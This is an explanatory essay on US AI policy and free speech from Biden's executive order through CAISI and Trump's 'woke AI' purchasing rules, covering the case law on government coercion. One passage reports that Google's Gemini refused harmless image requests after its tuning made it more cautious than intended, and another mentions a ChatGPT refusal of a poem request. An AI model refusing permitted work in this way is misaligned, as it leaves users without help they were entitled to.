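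Cruz raised the consortium again while investigating the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that had received federal grants. He complained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* that AISI had tasked consortium members with promoting "fairness" in AI. The founding plans include such work, but the consortium was so large that membership is weak evidence of any one organisation's aims.

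### When voluntary guidance becomes coercion

American courts have long accepted that a request can amount to a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unfit for the young. The commission could not punish anyone, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done in response. The Court held that this was censorship. The fact that NIST cannot fine anyone therefore does not refute the Republican argument.

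The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous decision in May 2024. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that licenses and fines insurers. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, she issued letters encouraging insurers and banks to consider whether doing business with gun groups could harm their reputations. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she also told executives at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped insuring such groups. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use the power of their office to punish or suppress it.

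Under *Vullo*, a court asks whether someone could reasonably take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges look at the official's wording and tone, whether she has authority over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences. The Court held that the NRA's allegations, if true, would mean Vullo had broken the law. It let the case proceed without deciding whether they were true.

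NIST's guide alone would probably pass this test. Its tone is technical, it mentions no penalties, and NIST does not regulate AI companies. Republicans have a better case if they consider the administration's actions as a whole. In April 2023 four federal agencies with enforcement powers jointly warned that they would apply existing law to discrimination by automated systems. That July, news outlets reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, partly over false statements ChatGPT had made about people. Eight days later OpenAI was among the companies that promised the White House to test their models and to research bias. A company in that position might well have felt it had little choice but to agree.

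Still, the four agencies mostly addressed decisions about loans, jobs and housing, and the false statements in the OpenAI investigation could injure real people. To match *Vullo*, someone would have to show that an official had offered leniency or threatened trouble to change what a model told its users about a matter of opinion. The NRA alleged that kind of pressure in its account of the Lloyd's meeting.

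*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided four weeks after *Vullo*, set no new rule about coercion. The plaintiffs sought an injunction, which governs future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their posts because of something an official did. *Supreme Court Rules in Jawboning Case* (Gluck, 2024) quotes Barrett's refusal to review "years-long communications between dozens of federal officials" without such a link. Howe reported that she also doubted an injunction against the officials would help, since the platforms could keep enforcing their rules anyway.

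The Court left open both the question of coercion and how far officials can encourage a company before the company's decision counts as the government's own. The lower courts had treated such encouragement as a separate violation. Calvert (2024), in *Reflections on Murthy v. Missouri*, called the decision a missed opportunity because it left the encouragement question open. Dorf on Law's *The Hidden Merits Ruling in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) suggests that Barrett's reasoning still bears on the merits. If the platforms were exercising their own judgement, the injury is hard to trace to officials, and for much the same reason it is hard to say that officials compelled the platforms' decisions.

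Both parties can use *Murthy* in the dispute over AI. Democrats can say that the Republican argument has the same flaw that defeated the plaintiffs, because it doesn't connect a particular official to a particular output. Republicans can say that the ruling leaves people with almost no remedy. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that it had made "backdoor censorship" much harder to challenge. AI would make it harder still, because a deleted post at least has a date and a stated reason, while a chatbot's reluctance to discuss a subject may come from thousands of training examples. A user could hardly prove that an official was behind them. The developer could, but companies rarely sue the governments that regulate them.

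### Google's Gemini images

The House staff's main example of distorted models is a set of images from Google's Gemini chatbot, which began letting users generate pictures of people in February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got some images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms, and requests for America's founders, Vikings and popes produced similar anachronisms. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google suspended the feature on February 22, about three weeks after launching it.

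Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day what had gone wrong. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because it reasoned that someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want to see only one ethnic group. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was obviously wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, so it refused harmless prompts.

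The incident is good evidence that a developer trying to correct for bias can end up with a product that misrepresents history. It also supports the complaint that the phrase "harmful bias" hides a choice. A company that responded clumsily to NIST's later criticism of image generators could make the same mistake.

The images are much weaker evidence about the government. The House staff hedged the connection between federal policy and the images with the words "may have". NIST did not publish a draft of its generative AI guide until April 2024, two months after the images, and AISI signed its first testing agreements that August, so neither can have caused the problem. The earlier documents, such as Biden's AI blueprint of 2022, the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023, and the order, are broader, and none of them mentions adding diversity to historical pictures.

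Developers also had their own reasons to counter bias. Google had promised to avoid "creating or reinforcing unfair bias" in the AI principles it published in June 2018, during Trump's first term. In July 2022 OpenAI changed its DALL-E 2 image generator to produce a more varied set of people when a request didn't specify race or sex. Image generators at the time tended to show chief executives as white men and to repeat other stereotypes, which embarrassed companies that wanted to sell them around the world. These motives are enough to explain the images, though they don't rule out government pressure as well.

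Correspondence between officials and Google could settle the question. In March 2025 Jordan asked 16 technology companies, including Alphabet, for their communications with the Biden administration about AI and lawful speech. He was still asking three months after his staff's report, which suggests that the committee did not yet have proof of coercion. Google withdrew the feature within weeks because the public mocked it, which also counts against the argument, though a subtler slant in written answers might have lasted longer.

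### Testing a model and blocking one

The part of the censorship argument most relevant to catastrophic risk concerns government access to unreleased models. When AISI tested Claude and o1 with hacking exercises, no user lost access to an answer, and both companies remained free to release their models unchanged. Such tests measure what a model can do without restricting speech.

Tests can affect speech indirectly, however. If developers expect officials to count how often a model answers dangerous questions about chemistry, they have a reason to make it refuse more of them, including some lawful questions from chemists. This harm is real but limited to a narrow range of technical information. If officials counted misleading answers about elections, developers would have the same reason to restrict political opinion. The harm to free speech therefore depends mostly on what the government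 measures.

The law on compulsory reports makes a similar distinction. In September 2024, a federal appeals court found in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making large social media platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court reasoned that these reports forced companies to take positions on contested subjects. A duty to report "discriminatory or misleading" answers from AI models would raise the same problem, whereas a duty to report whether a model can find software flaws is much closer to the factual safety disclosures that governments require from many industries.

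A power to block a model would raise harder questions because courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before anyone can hear it. The closest precedent may be *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court allowed advance review only if the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected speech, act within a short fixed time and get a prompt decision from a court. An agency that could hold back a chatbot indefinitely because it was "unsafe" would meet none of these conditions.

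The films may not be the right comparison, since courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that a platform can express itself by selecting and arranging other people's posts, which suggests that a developer who shapes a model's answers may have similar rights. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as protected speech.

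Much would also depend on why the government blocked a model. Blocking one because it could break into computer networks on its own would regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. Instructions for making a biological weapon are harder to classify because they consist of words. In 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no higher court ruled on it. An order blocking a model for biased or misleading views would almost certainly be unconstitutional if the model's output counts as speech.

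Biden's order gave officials no power to block a model's release, so the claim that they had become gatekeepers must rest on informal influence or on fear of what a later law might allow. Informal influence is possible, because a company that has promised officials early access might hesitate to release a model over their objections. But AISI took no position on release in its reports on Claude and o1.

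### Lukianoff's warning and Andreessen's

Greg Lukianoff, who heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a non-partisan free speech group, argued in written testimony that people acquire knowledge slowly, by testing one another's claims, and that this works only if no central authority decides which claims to allow (Lukianoff, 2024, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*). He wrote that AI could speed up this process enormously, but that a panic over its dangers could instead let a few people decide "what speech, ideas, and even questions are permitted" in the name of safety. His argument does not depend on what Biden's officials had done.

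He thought this would happen through the market. Heavy regulation would raise costs to a level only the largest companies could bear, leaving fewer developers. Those that remained would depend on the government's favour and share the outlook of the same expert class. Eventually most people would get their information from a few similar models, and errors these models shared would pass for established fact. Competing models would let people notice such errors. On this account, regulation could damage free inquiry even if nobody in government intended censorship.

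Lukianoff's argument is strongest against licensing and weakest against testing. Reporting adds little to the cost of a training run that already takes tens of millions of dollars or more, and a small developer would have fallen below the order's threshold. He also assumed that spreading AI widely is the best protection against its misuse. That is plausible for propaganda, which people can answer with better arguments, but less so for biological weapons, where one successful attacker could do enormous harm however many other people had good models. Someone who takes that danger seriously can share his fear of a speech regulator and still want the government to test models for it.

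Lukianoff told the panel that ChatGPT had refused to write a poem about why Jim Jordan was the country's best politician. Seven minutes later, according to Techdirt's *Congressional Witness Claims ChatGPT Won't Write Poems Praising Jim Jordan*, Stacey Plaskett, the panel's senior Democrat, produced one. She later entered a dozen poems into the record, eleven of them praising Republicans. A single refusal proves little, because chatbots answer the same request differently from one occasion to the next, though for the same reason the poems do not show that Lukianoff's staff misreported the refusal. Techdirt added that a private company may refuse any writing request without raising a First Amendment issue.

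Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a related charge before the order was issued. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he accepted that any service will ban some material, such as child pornography. But he argued that once a system for banning material exists, officials and activists will always demand that it ban more, and he believed this had happened on social media. He saw the same people and the same ways of thinking in AI safety, and urged readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI".

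Andreessen accused the companies' own staff and their allies as much as the government. Developers do train models to refuse requests, which makes his charge easier to support. But the First Amendment protects their right to do so, which makes the charge harder to turn into law. It has been less accurate as a prediction about government, since AISI's published evaluations focused on security.

He also suspected that large AI companies talked up the dangers to get rules that would keep out smaller rivals. Cruz took up this theme at a committee meeting in July 2024. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he describes companies that call their own products dangerous, place former employees in government and then applaud the rules that result. Cruz grouped disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human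 race" together as supposed dangers of AI, which made it easy to dismiss them all at once.

In a podcast interview in December 2024, Andreessen said Biden officials had told him that spring not to bother funding AI start-ups, because the government would allow only a few large companies and control them closely. The claim rests on his recollection, and his firm invests in the start-ups that such a policy would have ruined. The administration's published policy was the opposite of what he described. The order told agencies to promote competition in AI, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended against restricting models whose weights anyone can download, at least until there was better evidence of danger.

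### The precedent of CISA

The history of CISA is the best reason to worry about an agency that now tests only for weapons. CISA moved from guarding infrastructure to tracking false information in steps that each had a logic and looked modest to the people who took them. Election systems had counted as critical infrastructure since the Obama administration, and false claims about how to vote can disrupt an election. In 2021, Easterly said the most critical infrastructure was "our cognitive infrastructure", by which she meant how people think.

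The Senate Commerce Committee found that the usual checks did little to stop this. Neither the department's inspector general, who audited the work on misinformation, nor the companies that received the reports asked whether the law allowed it. "Safety" can be interpreted at least as broadly as "infrastructure", and Biden's administration set up AISI without a statute defining its job, so a future director could add misinformation to the institute's tests without asking Congress.

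The comparison has limits. CISA forwarded posts to companies that already had rules against them and staff ready to take them down, so an email could have an effect within hours. AISI's evaluators had no comparable way to change what a model told the public. Their successors at CAISI have limited their work to security under a Republican president. In a June letter, Sen. Budd's office (2026) commended CAISI's published research on security vulnerabilities, citing its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Almost any agency could expand beyond its purpose, so the precedent supports writing limits into law more than it supports having no tests.

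The Senate committee reached much the same view. It recommended that legislators stop CAISI from "curtailing speech in the name of addressing harms" before they consider any new AI regulation, and that they create a way for companies to report pressure from officials. It did not ask Congress to abolish the centre. Rep. Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act would let citizens sue federal employees who use AI to violate their right to free speech. Her office's announcement, *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, presents the bill as a response to the House report of December 2024 and to a policy framework that Trump issued in March 2026.

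Such a law would give people a right to sue, but they would still have to show that their injury is traceable to the defendant, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed to do. That requirement comes from the Constitution, and Congress cannot waive it. Limits on what CAISI may test would be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to prove why a chatbot gave a particular answer. They would also protect people from officials of either party. After the February 2024 hearing, the R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of "Weaponized" Government* observed that both Republicans and Democrats worried about a White House pressuring technology companies over speech.

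## The 2024 Republican platform and the repeal of the order

Donald Trump attacked Biden's order as censorship a year before House Republicans set out that argument in full. On December 2, 2023, less than five weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel it and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" on his first day back in office, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He made the pledge in what Barton (2023), in *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*, called a "meandering address" about the coming caucuses and his opponents.

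Trump's stated reason, as quoted by The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet, was that Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had just admitted to "weaponizing artificial intelligence to target American citizens for political speech". The Washington Examiner gave a much milder account, in which Mayorkas had spoken in favour of AI and of progress in handling its risks, including misinformation.

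The complaint in Iowa was about officials using AI to find and remove people's posts. Jordan's committee made the same complaint about science grants two months later. But Biden's order did not tell agencies to use AI this way, so repealing it would not have stopped them.

### The platform of July 2024

The Republican National Committee adopted a new party platform on July 8, 2024, and convention delegates approved it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The platform has two sentences on AI, between promises on cryptocurrency and space in a section called "Champion Innovation" (Republican Party, 2024). In the first, the party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order", which it said hinders innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". In the second, it offered "AI Development rooted in Free Speech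 and Human Flourishing" as the replacement.

In Iowa, Trump had objected to people using AI to censor others, but in the platform Republicans put the harm to innovation first and objected to political ideas built into AI itself.

The platform does not define its key phrases. "Radical Leftwing ideas" could mean the order's language on equity, its civil rights provisions or any supervision of AI companies. The party also did not explain whether "Free Speech" meant restraining the government or requiring developers to build models whose outputs reflect a wider range of views. These aims can conflict, because a developer may have a First Amendment right to decide what its model outputs. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told TIME that "human flourishing" was a subtle departure from established standards such as human rights and civil liberties.

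The plank left out catastrophic risk, AISI and the testing of models. The Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* (2024) noted that the platform as a whole also did not mention Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. This omission is surprising because the party is so concerned with content moderation. The RNC gave no further explanation when Defense One asked for one, and the Trump campaign did not reply, according to *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024).

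The platform was short partly because of how it was drafted. Platform committees usually combine speeches, policy papers and articles by many of a party's leaders, the historian Tevi Troy told WBUR (2024), but Trump dominated the party so thoroughly that his positions were the party's. His campaign had wanted a shorter platform, and the committee adopted a text that came from him. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) compared it to a transcript of one of his rallies. Two of his senior advisers, Chris LaCivita and Susie Wiles, had warned in a memo that opponents pick through "textbook-long platforms" and misrepresent them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the first time in 40 years, Republicans drop national abortion ban*. Russ Vought, later Trump's budget director, was the committee's policy director. Tim Chapman, who was about to take over former Vice President Mike Pence's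 foundation, complained that the party had abandoned an open process.

None of these accounts identifies who wrote the sentences on AI. The Iowa speech makes the campaign the most likely source, but the published record does not show whether an adviser, a donor or Trump chose the words.

### Why the party promised repeal

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Defense One that Biden's order "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". He argued that Biden should have worked with Congress first, and that the platform was a predictable backlash against what he described to the Washington Examiner as making AI law "by executive decree".

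This explains why Republicans who were open to a bipartisan bill might have hardened against the order. It fits the plank's wording less well, since the party objected to the order's ideas rather than how Biden had issued it. Trump later made AI policy by executive order too, so the objection to unilateral action probably did not matter much to him. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy American Policy Ventures also doubted that the order had become partisan in substance. He told Defense One that it still had support in both parties and that many critics would agree with its details, because it mostly gathered information.

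Others thought the real cause was the industry's dislike of regulation and that the cultural language was used to win support for repeal. TIME reported that TechNet, a trade group, had attacked the order as a threat to innovation since its introduction. NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, welcomed the prospect of repeal. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, who runs Andreessen Horowitz with Marc Andreessen, criticised efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D", a reference to the order's computation thresholds, and promised that the firm would back candidates who shared its views. In June 2024 Trump told the podcaster Logan Paul that "tech guys" in California had given his campaign $12 million. Few voters care about computation thresholds, and a promise to fight left-wing ideas gave repeal broader appeal.

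The plank's place next to the promises on cryptocurrency supports this view more than the order of events does. Trump's pledge in Iowa was about speech, and he made it six months before he boasted of the donations. The platform later added the complaint about innovation. Lobbyists may have reached him privately before the rally, but the public record suggests that the industry's argument was added to an existing cultural one.

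Trump probably also meant what he said about speech. Brookings recalled that during his first term he accused social media companies of silencing conservatives and threatened to regulate them or close them down. The largest platforms suspended his accounts in January 2021. But his grievance may have had the wrong target. Defense One observed that the order did not deal with social media moderation, apart from its provisions on labelling AI-generated content. Someone concerned only with speech could have removed the passages on equity and misleading output and kept the reports on biological weapons. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, told TIME that Americans should worry if the campaign regarded national security safeguards as radical liberal ideas.

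These explanations are compatible, and Thierer himself relied on more than one. After the election he told The Washington Times (2024) that he expected Republicans to resist "woke AI", by which he meant giving priority to diversity, equity and inclusion in technology policy. Most plausibly, Trump supplied the complaint about speech and the industry supplied the complaint about innovation. Because Biden had acted by executive order, a new president could satisfy both groups by revoking it on his own authority.

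### Revocation and Order 14179

Trump signed Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists Biden's AI order among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. In his opening statement of reasons, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but mentions neither AI nor censorship. The same day, he signed a separate order that forbade federal officials to abridge free speech unconstitutionally. That order responded to the pressure on social media companies and had no provision on AI, so it fulfilled the ban he had promised in Iowa only in this general form.

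The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalised it, so there was no regulation to repeal. A trade association official had told Defense One that repeal would probably be "inconsequential" apart from the reporting duty, because many of the order's deadlines had passed. Kaushik had pointed out that final rules would not lapse with the order, and these already included one applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes.

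Trump issued his replacement order on January 23. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In its statement of purpose, Trump wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order defines artificial intelligence but not ideological bias. It repeats the platform's phrase "human flourishing" but omits "free speech".

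Most of the order sets out a process. Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. The advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan. The Office of Management and Budget had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

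The office's new memos, issued in April 2025, kept the chief AI officers and still required agencies to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect someone's benefits or rights, before using them. Civil rights lawyers had feared that more would be cut. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had warned in Defense One that without Biden's order agencies would be "flying blind" about whether their systems made decisions based on race or sex.

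The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), presents the order as a promise kept and repeats much of the plank. But it replaces the party's cultural complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas" with one about regulation, "onerous and unnecessary government control". The order itself makes both complaints, the cultural one in its phrase about engineered social agendas.

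### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance combined the two complaints in a speech to the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told the audience that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the theme of an earlier conference (the British summit that Harris had attended in 2023). He added that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

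Vance said that the companies most eager for safety rules are often those that already dominate the market, so politicians should ask whom a rule would benefit. He then accused governments, businesses and non-profits of using AI to promote "ahistorical social agendas", citing image generators that showed George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He also criticised the European Union's Digital Services Act for "policing so-called misinformation". He argued that protecting a child from an online predator is quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers false.

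That last distinction is a good one, and legislators could apply it to AI by separating tests for weapons from tests for opinions. Vance did not separate them in Paris. He spoke of safety mostly as an obstacle to growth, though he conceded near the end that safety concerns had not vanished. He treated the theft and misuse of American AI by hostile states as a security matter. He also promised that the administration would ensure that American AI was free from ideological bias and never restricted free speech. Officials would have to judge which answers are biased to keep the first promise, and that is hard to reconcile with the promise on free speech.

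The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of "speech-limiting" European regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). Britain's left-of-centre government had explicitly separated security from social harms without describing the earlier work as censorship.

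### From AISI to CAISI

The future of the American institute was uncertain at the time. Fortune reported fears of deep staff cuts, but noted that such cuts would be hard to reconcile with the views of Howard Lutnick, the new Secretary of Commerce, who had praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing.

The first visible change came in March 2025, when NIST issued new instructions to the consortium of outside organisations that worked with AISI. NIST had listed "responsible AI" among the fields of expertise it wanted when it first invited members, but the new instructions dropped this phrase, along with "AI safety" and "AI fairness". NIST told partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", according to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025), which relied on reporting by WIRED. *Trump's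 US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) also found that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach NIST's scientists and partners.

Within nine months, "human flourishing", which the platform had not defined, became a goal for government-backed research. The new priority of reducing ideological bias also involved the institute more in questions of political opinion than its published tests of Claude and o1 had. To reduce ideological bias, a researcher must first decide what an unbiased answer to a political question would be. Republicans had not wanted officials to make that kind of judgement about misinformation.

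On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced that AISI would become CAISI. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives no examples of such censorship or regulations, and AISI had no power to regulate. Carvao (2025) found the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised both to free innovators from standards and to keep their systems secure to national security standards.

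The list of duties below Lutnick's statement is more informative than the statement itself. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", work AISI had already been doing. The department also told the centre to assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden "backdoors" and covert foreign influence, and to oppose burdensome regulation by other governments. The list omits bias, misinformation and the labelling of synthetic content. It also does not mention loss of human control, although the words "such as" allow for its inclusion.

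Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the announcement. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he described it as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Judging by the duties, he was largely right. Lutnick's explanation was aimed at people who distrusted the old institute, while the list of duties was addressed to the companies and agencies that would keep working with it.

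### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House published the action plan that Trump had ordered in January, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In a section on protecting free speech and "American values", officials told NIST to delete mentions of climate change, misinformation and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its general framework for managing AI risks. All three subjects have counterparts among the twelve risks in NIST's 2024 guide to generative AI. In the same section, officials recommended new conditions for the AI that the government buys, which became the basis of Trump's order on "woke AI".

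Brookings argued that this looked like censorship from the top, since the government was telling its own scientists which subjects to leave out and then tying contracts to its view of objectivity. The charge is weak for the framework alone, because the framework is voluntary and a company can study misinformation whether or not NIST mentions it. Yet Republicans had argued that NIST's voluntary guidance put pressure on developers when it included the word "misinformation." By the same reasoning, deleting the word puts some pressure on them too. The contract conditions are more serious because they make government money depend on a model's answers.

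Elsewhere in the plan, the administration took catastrophic risk seriously. It asked CAISI to work with developers to evaluate the most capable models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It proposed research on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers) and on ways to keep AI systems under control. It also wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Most of these proposals concerned safety in the narrow sense and could have appeared in a Democratic plan. The administration generally presented them as matters of security or reliability and avoided the word "safety".

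### What remained in 2026

NIST also dropped the word "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026, when it reopened the group as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption, and would help carry out the action plan, according to The National (2026). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups, including one on the bias and limitations of generative tools and one on chemical and biological security, which NIST described as a restart of a group from the consortium's earlier form. How much the change matters is hard to judge because, as FedScoop noted, NIST had never published records of the old consortium's meetings or achievements.

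The table compares the main parts of Biden's policy with what replaced them.

| Biden's policy | The Trump administration's change | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the largest models had to report to the government | Trump ended the duty in January 2025 | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Memos governed how agencies used and bought AI | The budget office replaced them in April 2025 | Chief AI officers and tests of high-impact systems |
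| AISI tested models before release | Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and revised its duties | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| A consortium advised AISI on safety | NIST dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the expected skills in 2025 and changed the name in 2026 | Groups on chemical and biological security and on bias |
| NIST's voluntary framework covered social and technical risks | The Action Plan called for deletions on misinformation, diversity and climate change | The framework itself, still voluntary |

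The changes in vocabulary mostly concerned social harms, as one would expect from the censorship charge. The largest legal change was the repeal of the order, which Trump had promised in the name of free speech. Its main legal effect was to release frontier developers from having to tell the government about dangers, such as biological weapons, that have little to do with speech.

Testing continued under CAISI, on both American and Chinese models. But American developers take part under voluntary agreements, and now that Biden's order has been repealed, officials can no longer use it to demand test results from a company that declines. CAISI's position is also insecure, because Lutnick changed the institute's name and duties with a press statement, and a later secretary could do the same.

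## Federal rules against ideological bias in AI models

Trump signed an executive order on July 23, 2025, adopting the purchasing proposal from the action plan the White House had published that day. He said Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Critics use "woke AI" for models they think favour progressive views over accuracy. Until then, Republicans had mostly complained that officials were trying to influence models' answers. Over the following year, the administration set its own terms for those answers, first in models the government buys and then, through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in models companies sell to the public.

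### The order on federal purchasing

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows the heads of federal agencies to buy only those large language models that developers have built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". Companies have to follow the principles only if they want federal contracts.

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual requests truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars a model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user has asked for those judgements or can readily find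 out about them.

That last exception makes the order milder than its title suggests. Trump told the budget office to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. He also told it to avoid demanding model weights and to leave vendors room for different approaches. A developer can apparently keep a political judgement in its model if it discloses that judgement, although the truth-seeking principle has no such exception.

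Trump's statement of purpose is less even-handed. DEI is the only ideology it names, and Trump defined DEI in AI to include both distorting facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. This makes it hard for a model to explain why companies hire some groups at lower rates than others. A model that never mentioned those concepts would leave out part of the evidence, but scholars disagree about how much they explain, so treating them as settled would not be neutral.

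Trump's examples of ideological bias are the Gemini images of popes, Vikings and America's founders, a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other races, and a model that advised against "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Few people would defend any of these outputs, so the examples give agencies little help with contested questions.

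Each new contract must require the model to comply with the principles. If a vendor fails to fix a violation within a reasonable time and the agency ends the contract, the vendor must pay the cost of removing the model from service.

### The budget office's memo

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to write guidance. Its director, Russ Vought, who had been policy director of the 2024 platform committee, issued memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), applied the rules to any language model that an agency buys. Vought exempted national security systems and models obtained under free open-source licences, though he encouraged agencies to follow the principles in national security systems too. He left out the words "such as DEI" when he restated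 the neutrality principle, so the version agencies work from does not single out one side.

Vendors show compliance mainly with documents. Every vendor has to supply four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary of the model, system or data, which usually covers training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

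Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can also ask for system prompts, the types of output that safety filters block, and results from bias tests such as paired prompts on political topics. It can ask which changes the developer made to comply with non-federal rules, such as those of Colorado or the European Union. Vought also included red-teaming for biased output. Senate investigators had objected when Biden's order extended that term beyond security testing.

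The memo sets no pass mark, requires no particular test and does not define ideological bias. Hickok (2026) criticised it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable and, at the latest, before extending them. Self-evaluation is a poor way to catch a vendor that hides a bias. But the alternative is for federal employees to grade a model's political answers, which is closer to what Republicans had accused Biden's officials of wanting.

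Vought told agencies to make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment" so that they could terminate a contract for default if a vendor refused to correct a violation. That wording may also expose vendors to liability under the False Claims Act, which Vought did not mention. Under that law, a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to payment can owe three times the government's losses. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

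### Order 14365 and Colorado's AI law

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws, the same day Vought issued the memo. The order tells the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order doesn't require developers to prove anything, and it sets no penalties for them. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill to preempt state laws, which Congress took up in 2026.

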